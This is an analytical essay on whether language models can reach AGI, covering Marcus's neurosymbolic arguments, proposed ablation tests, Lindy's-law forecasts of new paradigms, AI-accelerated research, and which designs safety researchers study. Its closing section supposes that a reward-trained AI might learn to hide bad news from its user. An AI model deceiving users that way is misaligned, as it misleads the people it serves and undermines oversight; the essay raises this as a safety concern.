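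### Does the code interpreter vindicate Marcus?

Marcus thinks the AI companies have already settled the matter in his favour. In *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* (2025), he points out that models such as OpenAI's o3 can call a Python interpreter, a conventional program that runs code. He says this combination, which he calls neurosymbolic, outperforms the language model alone. He quotes François Chollet, who considers it obvious that a language model with a code interpreter is neurosymbolic.

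Marcus's main target is Geoffrey Hinton, who told a G7 audience in 2018 that hybrids were as foolish as adding electricity to a petrol engine instead of building an electric car. Hinton also said that recent progress had come from data and not from people building programs into the systems. OpenAI later built a program into its system, so Marcus has a good case against Hinton. But claim 2, that deep learning will suffice, can still be true if a network uses a calculator for arithmetic.

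Marcus also says the companies are "innately building in that capacity, rather than learning it", which is only half right. OpenAI built the interpreter's connection to the model, but OpenAI (2025) reports that it used reinforcement learning to train o3 both to use tools and to decide when to use them. Suppose a user asks how many times the 13th fell on a Friday in the 20th century. The model has to decide to use a program because a program would count more reliably than it can, then write the program and check whether the answer is plausible. Python runs the code it receives, whether or not the code is right. A person might also use a spreadsheet for this question, and that wouldn't show that people lack general intelligence.

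Marcus himself comes close to conceding the point. He writes that the field is probably now stuck on getting models to understand when to use which tool, and that the code still comes from a system that depends heavily on similarity to its training examples. If so, the learned part of the system still has to do the difficult work, which is step 3 of the dilemma.

Marcus thinks the results from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of 2,500 questions by experts in over 100 disciplines, "seal the deal". Scientific American reported that xAI's Grok 4 scored 25.4% by itself and 38.6% with tools, while a version that uses several agents scored 44.4%. But the tools included web search as well as code, so some of the 13 extra points may have come from looking things up. Running several agents also takes more computation, so the scores don't show how much symbolic computation contributed.

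Marcus counts two other practices as borrowed from symbolic AI. Reasoning models search through several solutions and combine the results, and companies train models on the output of symbolic rules. Richard Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson" endorses search, so the success of search can't support Marcus's view over Sutton's. Rules that only generate training data are not part of the finished system.

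In April 2026 Marcus found a new example in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM* describes a file from the agent's leaked source code with 3,167 lines and 486 branch points, nested up to 12 levels deep. Marcus later counted 53 symbolic tools and 500,000 lines of symbolic code in a post on X. When someone asked why he considered laboratories' use of such software a failure, he replied that he didn't and saw the trend as vindication.

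Counting lines is a poor way to measure how much thinking a program does. Web browsers also contain enormous numbers of if-then branches, and Marcus wrote in 2025 that all the world's software relies on symbol manipulation. His more interesting claim is that Claude Code is better because it is neurosymbolic, not because of scaling. The leaked code alone can't settle this, but one could test it by running an old model in the new software and a new model in very simple software.

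Marcus's position goes further than his claim of vindication suggests. He doubts that adding interpreters to LLMs will lead to AGI, and thinks it may be a mistake to keep LLMs at the core. He has argued since 2001 that a mind needs explicit variables, structured representations that distinguish "horse rides astronaut" from "astronaut rides horse", and records that keep individuals separate from kinds. This is a serious version of claim 4, but the success of Python tools does little to support it.

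### A view that any outcome would confirm

Part of the problem is the word "neurosymbolic," whose definition Scientific American calls blurry. Marcus told the magazine's reporter that it covers "a very large universe" of approaches. The computer scientist Henry Kautz has a classification in which even an ordinary language model counts as neurosymbolic, because its inputs and outputs are words, which are symbols. In *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, Belle and Marcus argue that scaling alone is not enough, but acknowledge that there are many ways to build the alternative.

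The middle view is defined so broadly that an AGI consisting of an LLM and a Python interpreter would confirm it, and so would one built around a logic engine. If no AGI appeared, a supporter could say that nobody had found the right combination yet.

Claim 4 can avoid this problem because it rules something out. It would be false if one network did nearly all the intellectual work people can do, with no designed part doing any of the thinking. That condition is clearer than any that would refute "machine learning will get there eventually." Confirming claim 4 is harder than refuting it. Finding a logic engine inside an AGI wouldn't be enough, since the engine might be there for convenience. Anyone who holds the view should therefore name the designed part they think AGI needs, say what it does and predict what would go wrong without it.

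The middle view also gets undeserved credit for falling between the other two. If one witness places a suspect in Paris and another places him in Rome, the police have no reason to search Turin. Likewise, strong disagreement between two groups of experts is no reason to assume that the truth lies between them.

Claim 4 isn't especially cautious, because it requires two things to be true. Someone who is 90% sure that AGI needs machine learning, and thinks that if it does there is a 40% chance it also needs a designed part, should give claim 4 a probability of 0.9 × 0.4 = 36%. A person who holds claim 4 is committed to more than someone who merely doubts that learning is enough, although they may sound more moderate.

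A researcher who mixes methods also doesn't have to hold claim 4. Leslie Kaelbling, a roboticist at MIT, told the magazine that she is a magpie who will do anything that makes her robots better. She could use a symbolic planner this year and drop it next year without changing her mind about AGI.

### Will better models absorb the designed parts?

Sutton expects designed parts to help for a while and then hinder progress. He said in 2025 that adding a more manually crafted symbolic element to today's AI is "probably a mistake".

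Anthropic's engineer saw something like this within a few months. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish work too early as it approached what it took to be the limit of its context window, so the software had to clear the window and pass notes to a fresh agent. Opus 4.5 mostly stopped doing this, and the engineer dropped the resets. Opus 4.6 also didn't need the rule that divided a project into short sprints. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* now recommends that developers strip down the software around a model, because it encodes assumptions about what the model can't do.

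The parts that disappeared had organised the work but done no reasoning, so their disappearance is only weak evidence about what will happen to a logic engine. Other parts remained useful. Without the planner, the generator started coding too soon and built a program with fewer features. The evaluator was a waste of money on tasks that Opus 4.6 already did reliably, but it still helped with tasks at the edge of the model's ability.

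A defender of claim 4 could argue that every model has such an edge, so designed parts will always be useful. That may be true, but it doesn't support the claim, because AGI means matching what people can do, which is a fixed range. Once a model covers that range by itself, a part that helps only with harder problems may be valuable for superhuman work but isn't needed for AGI.

A better defence is that designed parts reduce the need for data. Jiayuan Mao, an AI researcher who did her doctorate with Kaelbling, built a system in which a network recognises objects and a symbolic algorithm answers questions about them, such as whether the rubber object is behind the green one. She told Scientific American that a pure network would need 700,000 examples to reach 99% accuracy. Her system needs 70,000, and reaches 92% with 7,000.

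If this is typical, designed parts should last longest where data are expensive, as in robotics. But a network that needs ten times as much data may still be able to learn, so the saving suggests that absorption will be slower, not that it will stop. The saving might still matter for the first AGI if somebody can build a hybrid years before there is enough data for a pure network. Mao herself hopes that systems will eventually invent their own symbols and algorithms, so that people no longer have to design them.

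Some designed parts will also remain because they are cheap or easy to inspect, so looking inside future products won't settle the dispute.

### Three tests

The following experiments would separate a necessary part from a convenient one:

1. Remove the designed part, but leave the system the same computing budget and information. If it can still do the work, the part wasn't necessary.
2. Replace it with a learned part trained for the same job. If this works equally well, the system may need several parts, but people don't have to design this one.
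3. Repeat both experiments with better models on the same tasks, and check whether the difference shrinks.

The test should use tasks that people can do without the part in question. Otherwise people would fail too, and the result would not show whether there is a gap between learned systems and people.

Removing a component can be misleading by itself, which is why the replacement test matters most. A petrol engine won't run without spark plugs, but a diesel engine doesn't have any. Similarly, a system built around a logic engine will probably fail without it, even if another design would work well without one.

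### A language model with a Python interpreter

Removing Python certainly hurts performance on long calculations, because uncaught errors compound. A learned replacement for the interpreter would have the same problem unless it were almost perfectly reliable. But a person with a pencil would do much worse, so by the rule about human tasks, this isn't evidence for claim 4.

The mathematics contest AIME is a fairer test because contestants aren't allowed calculators, and o3-mini scored 87.3% without tools. OpenAI reports that o3 scored 98.4% on the 2025 contest with Python, but warns against comparing scores achieved with tools to those achieved without them. The difference between the two scores therefore doesn't measure what Python adds, though most of the ability was evidently there without it.

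Models also seem to need tools less as they improve. On AIME, a tool could have added up to 90.7 points to GPT-4o's score, but at most 12.7 to o3-mini's.

Python counts as equipment by these tests. An AGI made of a language model and an interpreter would support claim 1 or claim 2, and its builders could reasonably call it a success for machine learning. Python would no longer count as equipment if better models without it kept failing at something people can do on paper, such as planning a household budget or a wedding seating chart that keeps apart guests who dislike each other.

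### An architecture with a hand-designed core

Nobody has yet built a cognitive architecture that has a hand-designed reasoning core and can do a wide range of human work, so the tests can only be tried on small systems. The closest example is a robot experiment by Timothy Duggan and colleagues at Tufts University, which Marcus describes in *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*. They compared two vision-language-action models, which are networks that turn images and instructions into movements, with a hybrid that contains a symbolic planner.

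| Tower of Hanoi task | Hybrid with symbolic planner | Vision-language-action models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Three blocks | 95% | 34% (the better one) |
| Four blocks, a version the systems hadn't seen | 78% | Both failed |

The hybrid also used almost a hundred times less energy. Marcus is right that it generalised far better, but he admits that Duggan and colleagues built it for this purpose, so it isn't a general system.

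Removing the planner from the hybrid would show little, because nothing else in it could decide the order of the moves. A better experiment would have an ordinary language model write the list of moves and keep the rest of the robot unchanged. The replacement would probably work, since three blocks take seven moves and four take 15, and reasoning models were already solving larger towers in 2025. If it did, the experiment would still be a good argument for separating planning from movement, but not for writing the planner by hand.

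The planner doesn't seem to have been the weak point on four blocks either. A 95% success rate over seven moves implies about 99.3% per move, if the moves fail independently. At that rate, the hybrid would have completed 15 moves 90% of the time, but it succeeded 78% of the time. The puzzle's rules are the same for any number of blocks, so the additional failures probably came from seeing or handling the blocks.

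For a full architecture such as Ben Goertzel's Hyperon, the replacement test would keep the shared memory but replace the designed logic with a language model for drawing inferences. The tasks could include working out who knew what in an inheritance dispute, which a patient person can do without a logic engine. If Claim 4 is right, the version with the designed logic will do better and will stay ahead as language models improve.

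Such a test would have to measure translation separately. Marcus and Doug Lenat, the founder of the common-sense project Cyc, once asked GPT-3 to put a sentence about touching a blue object in Paris into Cyc's formal language. The result impressed the Cyc team at first, but it implied that the thing touching the object was a date. A careless experimenter would blame the logic for whatever followed. (GPT-3 is very old now, and current models should make fewer such mistakes.)

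Brandon Colelough of the University of Maryland thinks the missing piece is a flexible "conductor" that oversees neural and symbolic parts in any domain. He told Scientific American that this "would be AGI for me". If he's right, researchers should try both learned and hand-designed conductors. If a learned one worked, the believers would have their general learned part, which would use the symbolic engines as tools. If only a designed one worked, and learned ones kept failing as models improved, that would be excellent evidence for claim 4.

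### Which versions survive

| Version of the middle view | What happens without the designed part | What happens with a learned replacement | As models improve | Claim it fits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Learned models will use designed tools | Long, exact jobs suffer, as they would for people | It works for short jobs but is wasteful for long ones | The need falls on work people do unaided | 1 or 2 |
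| Designed parts are temporary supports | Today's systems get worse | It works once there is enough data | The need disappears | 1, 2 or 3 |
| General ability comes from several interacting parts | The system fails | It works | The system may still need several parts, but all can be learned | 2 or 3 |
| A designed core does thinking that learning can't supply | The system fails | It fails | The difference remains | 4 |

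The first three versions survive the dilemma, but only as views about how to build a system whose general ability is learned. Current practice gives them reasonable support, and a believer can accept all of them. The view that designed parts are temporary could also be very important in practice, if the first AGI needs a designed part and its successors don't.

Only the designed core is a distinct position. It is consistent, it makes a definite prediction, and the dilemma doesn't apply to it. But the evidence for it comes almost entirely from narrow problems with exact rules, and for most of those problems nobody has tried a good learned replacement.

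Marcus's bet with Miles Brundage won't decide the matter, because it is about what AI can do, not how it does it. If Marcus wins, the missing piece could be either a designed core or a better way of learning.

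## What follows if a further breakthrough is needed?

LLMs may be unable to become AGI, since they learn slowly and mostly stop learning when their training ends. If so, AGI needs a new method, and its timing depends on how long that method takes to find. People often argue that AGI is too far off to worry about because it needs a new method, but that need alone doesn't show how long the search will take.

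### Alexander's estimate

In May 2026 Scott Alexander put numbers on the wait in Astral Codex Ten. He used Lindy's law, a rule of thumb named after a New York delicatessen where people gossiped about how long comedians' careers would last. If T years have passed since the last advance of a given size, the law puts the chance of another within t years at

t / (T + t)

The formula follows if we assume that we are at a random point in the gap between two advances:

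1. If t years remain, the whole gap is T + t years long, and the share that has already passed is T/(T + t).
2. At a random point, this share is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1.
3. At most t years remain if the share is at least T/(T + t). The chance of that is 1 − T/(T + t), which equals t/(T + t).

The transformer was nine years old when Alexander wrote, so T = 9, and the chance of an equally big advance is 3/12 = 25% within three years and 9/18 = 50% within nine. For an advance as big as modern deep learning, which dates from 2010, T = 16, and the chance is 25% within about five years and 50% within 16.

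People who expect LLMs to be enough think AGI will take roughly the same three to five years. So Alexander argues that even someone sure a new paradigm is necessary should put the chance of getting it that soon at one in four.

The formula also gives a one-in-four chance that the next transformer-sized advance takes more than 27 years, so it doesn't show that AGI is near. But it does make it hard to say confidently that AGI is far off. For the chance of a breakthrough within ten years to be only 5%, T would have to be 190. The missing idea would then be about as big as the general-purpose computer, which Charles Babbage was designing in the 1830s.

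### Does Lindy's law apply to research?

The weakest assumption is that we are at a random point in the gap. People ask about the next paradigm when something prompts them to, such as a disappointing model or a promising rival. They also know things that are not included in the formula, such as which ideas have already failed.

Alexander's own list of landmarks allows a rough test of the formula: neural networks in the 1950s, multi-layer networks in 1967, deep learning in 2010 and the transformer in 2017. In 1976, nine years after the second landmark, the formula would have given even odds of another by 1985. The next one came in 2010, 34 years later. The formula gave a 9/43 = 21% chance of a wait at least that long, so this doesn't refute it, but anyone who had planned around the median would have expected the landmark 25 years too early.

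Another method is to use the average rate. Three advances in the 68 years since the perceptron of 1958 is one every 23 years or so. If they arrive at random at a steady rate, the chance of one within t years is

1 − e^(−t/23)

Estimating the rate of breakthroughs from three past advances gives a 25% chance of another within about six and a half years, about a third within a decade and 50% within 16 years. These figures are rough because three advances are very few to estimate a rate from.

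Later discoveries may also be harder than earlier ones. Alexander replies that a growing field gets more researchers, which keeps the time between advances roughly constant. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that steady progress in industries from farming to semiconductors has indeed needed ever more research effort. It also cites estimates that staff numbers at leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025. That growth can't last, because a field that started with 5,000 people and tripled every year would employ nearly everyone on Earth after 13 years.

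Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* reports that the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas found that each unit of AI progress takes more resources than the last. Alexander calls Lindy's law a useful upper bound on the wait for a breakthrough. That seems too confident unless AI systems can take over research when the supply of human researchers runs out.

### How big is the missing piece?

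The choice of starting event matters much more than any of this:

| Last advance of the same size | T in 2026 | One-in-four chance within | Even odds within |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Models that reason at length, 2024 | 2 years | 8 months | 2 years |
| Chatbots trained on human feedback, 2022 | 4 years | 16 months | 4 years |
| Transformer, 2017 | 9 years | 3 years | 9 years |
| Modern deep learning, 2010 | 16 years | 5 years | 16 years |
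| Popularisation of backpropagation, 1986 | 40 years | 13 years | 40 years |
| Perceptron, 1958 | 68 years | 23 years | 68 years |

Alexander's list leaves out backpropagation, although deep learning depends on it. A sceptic who considers the missing idea as fundamental as backpropagation gets a median of 40 years from the same formula.

Much of the disagreement between the two camps is over which row of the table is right, which the formula can't be used to determine. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* describes such a disagreement over continual learning. Dwarkesh Patel called its absence a "huge huge problem" that would take more than a few years to solve, and Ilya Sutskever agreed. Anthropic's Dario Amodei said there was some evidence that the problem was easier than it seemed, and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. Patel's view falls near the middle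 of the table and Douglas's near the top. The experiments published so far don't clearly fulfil Douglas's prediction.

### From a discovery to AGI

AGI might also need two breakthroughs, such as a way to keep learning and a way to plan in an unfamiliar world. Suppose both are as big as the transformer, and researchers look for them at the same time. If the searches are independent, the chance of finding both within t years is

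(t / (9 + t))²

The one-in-four point moves from three years to nine, and the median from nine years to about 22. This is probably too pessimistic, because anything that speeds up one search is likely to help the other, and a single discovery might solve both problems. But a sceptic who can name several separate missing pieces has a much better case for a long wait than one who names only LLMs' biggest fault.

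A new method also takes time to mature. ChatGPT appeared five years after the transformer, but Alexander says most of that time went on scaling up, and the necessary computers now exist, so he expects a new paradigm to start roughly where LLMs stop. The history of backpropagation partly supports him, because the method needed more data and faster chips, which took a quarter of a century to arrive. But a method that suits different chips, or learns by acting in the world instead of reading, would benefit less from today's data centres and text collections. If development takes another five years, the chance that one transformer-sized discovery leads to AGI by 2036 falls from 10/19 = 53% to 5/14 = 36%.

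Patel was much less hopeful in 2023. He wrote in *Will scaling work?* that if scaling failed, the path to AGI would be "much longer and more intractable". The essay's invented Skeptic argues that a new architecture probably wouldn't help. Models would need a bigger improvement in learning from limited data than the move from LSTMs to transformers brought, and that move took more than 20 years, even though the easiest discoveries were still available.

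This is a useful correction to Alexander, because how much a breakthrough would have to achieve matters as well as when one might come. But the Skeptic was worried about the shortage of text, which companies have since partly worked around. Children also show that a huge improvement is possible, though nobody knows how hard it is to find.

Alexander also thinks the laboratories won't seriously pursue new paradigms while scaling still works. If scaling stopped working, he expects a few months of confusion while they tried the alternatives they already had. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten doubted that they were waiting, and asked what Sutskever's company would be working on if not new paradigms. If the commenter is right, capable people with billions of dollars are already searching and haven't yet found the answer, so a few months seems optimistic.

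### Could AI systems shorten the search?

An LLM that isn't AGI might still help discover a method that leads to AGI. In the fastest scenarios that Transformer describes, AI automates AI research and then finds a learning algorithm as efficient as a person's, all within months.

Cunningham and colleagues model the feedback involved. Better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI helps researchers find better algorithms. Progress keeps accelerating without more people or computers if

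r × s × c > 1

- r is the return to research, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Both have roughly tripled each year, so r ≈ 1.
- s is the proportional increase in research effort from one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index.
- c is the number of index points gained when algorithms become about 2.7 times as efficient. The estimate is 6.5.

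The threshold for s is therefore 1/6.5, or about 15% per point. Cunningham and colleagues estimated the current value of s from the 16-point gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8, and from a survey in which Anthropic's engineers said Claude made them four times as productive. This gives ln(4)/16 ≈ 0.087, or about 9% per point. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, but also that s is rising.

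The futurist Ramez Naam (2026) argues in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. The 9% figure implies that less than a twofold increase would be enough. But technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times, and with those gains the same calculation gives a required increase of about 3.5 to 7 times, much closer to Naam's range. The disagreement is therefore largely about how useful AI is to researchers now, which nobody has measured well.

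Naam's best evidence comes from OpenAI's own research tasks. On tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, its models succeeded without help only 86% of the time. At that rate, they would complete a series of ten such tasks 22% of the time if nobody corrected their mistakes. He expects AI to improve itself autonomously at some point, but he doubts that this will lead to runaway superintelligence without a major conceptual breakthrough.

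This is a good argument against an imminent explosion but a weaker one against a shorter search, because people can correct the mistakes. A loop below the threshold still speeds up progress. At 9% per point its strength is about 0.56, so one unit of progress leads to another 0.56, then 0.31 and so on, for a total of about 2.3 units. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) also finds that progress can be rapid without being self-amplifying.

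METR has since found signs of such a speed-up. It spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and reported in November 2026 that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's rough guess that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. METR warned that its index covers tasks that are easy to check, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most useful. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, most of the help came from AI assisting human researchers.

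If the search for a new paradigm also ran at twice its old speed, each year would count double in Alexander's formula. There would then be a one-in-four chance of a transformer-sized advance within 18 months instead of three years. But faster improvement of existing models is poor evidence that this search has sped up.

Cunningham and colleagues explain why AI might speed up one kind of research much more than another. Suppose training a model involves two processes that cost $50 million each, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times cheaper reduces the total from $100 million to $55 million, and even making it free would only halve the total. They call the resulting burst of progress a "growth spurt", and suggest that AI will help most where results are cheap to check, as in making a finished model run faster. New architectures are expensive to check, because an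 idea that works in a small model may fail in a large one, and some ideas may help only in large models.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that AI was speeding up the company's research. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he also noted METR's conclusion that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. Running more copies of an AI may not help much either. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam finds that many agents working in parallel solve problems faster, but their advantage on harder problems levels off quickly. He leaves open whether they could make conceptual breakthroughs.

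Patel now thinks AI models could find the breakthrough themselves. Noahpinion quotes him as saying that AI research resembles mathematics, where models make progress through persistence and by connecting ideas from neighbouring fields. This is plausible for ideas that a small experiment can test, but less convincing for those that need a large one, since even a brilliant proposal may have to wait for a very expensive training run. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 already went on experiments.

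A narrow system optimized only to raise its benchmark scores might still find an algorithm that learns from little data and keeps learning after deployment. In a note for METR (2026), Cunningham and Parker Whitfill wrote that they couldn't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. That seems right, and it is another reason not to treat "LLMs aren't enough" as a forecast of when AGI will arrive.

### What the dispute changes in safety research

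Researchers who want advanced AI to be safe have to decide which kind of AI to study. In his 2016 essay "Prosaic AI Alignment", Paul Christiano argued for studying AGI built from known methods, such as neural networks and reinforcement learning, without new ideas about how intelligence works. ("Alignment" means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers intend.) He didn't claim that AGI would certainly be built this way, but he argued that if it were, building it might teach researchers nothing that made alignment easier, so they had no reason to put off working on the problem.

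This can make sense even for someone who expects a new paradigm. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the chance of AGI coming from known methods is 30%, and that researchers learn four times as much when they can test their ideas on existing systems. Work on known methods is then worth 0.3 × 4 = 1.2, compared with 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 for work on unknown ones. Known methods could also produce AGI sooner, which would leave less time to prepare.

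Christiano is now far more worried about timing. Zvi (2026) quotes him in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* as saying there is a reasonable chance that within a year companies will produce systems much better than people at almost everything. Anyone who agrees has little reason to spend that year working on hypothetical designs.

Steven Byrnes prepares for a different kind of system, which he calls brain-like AGI. He divides the brain into a large part that learns from experience and a smaller part that supplies inborn drives, such as hunger and the desire for company. An AGI built this way would keep learning, build a model of the world and choose actions it expected to be rewarding. The safety problem would then be how to write its reward function.

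A system rewarded whenever its user looks pleased might learn to be helpful, or it might learn to hide bad news. The text that LLMs learn from contains many examples of ordinary decency, and Byrnes thinks much of their apparent kindness comes from imitating it. A system that learned mainly from rewards wouldn't have that advantage. In Shapira's interview *AI Genius Returns To Warn Of "Ruthless Sociopathic AI"*, Byrnes discusses why friendly behaviour in today's AI agents may be a bad guide to how later ones will behave. He has proposed studying how the human brain produces compassion and other social instincts, in the hope of building something similar.

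Nobody can test this work on a brain-like AGI. Byrnes may have the wrong design in mind, in which case much of his work would be wasted. But some safety research would carry over to almost any design. Protecting a model from thieves doesn't depend on how the model works, and methods for interpreting neural networks could help with any AGI that, like LLMs, used deep learning. Reading a model's written reasoning is much less likely to carry over, because a new system might not reason in words.

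Christiano's argument also gets weaker as more people act on it. If a thousand researchers study LLMs and ten study brain-like designs, an eleventh person studying brain-like designs may well contribute more than one more person studying LLMs. Byrnes has also argued that a new kind of system could go from unimpressive to extremely powerful with little further research. If that happened, researchers who had waited for a working example would have very little time to learn from it.
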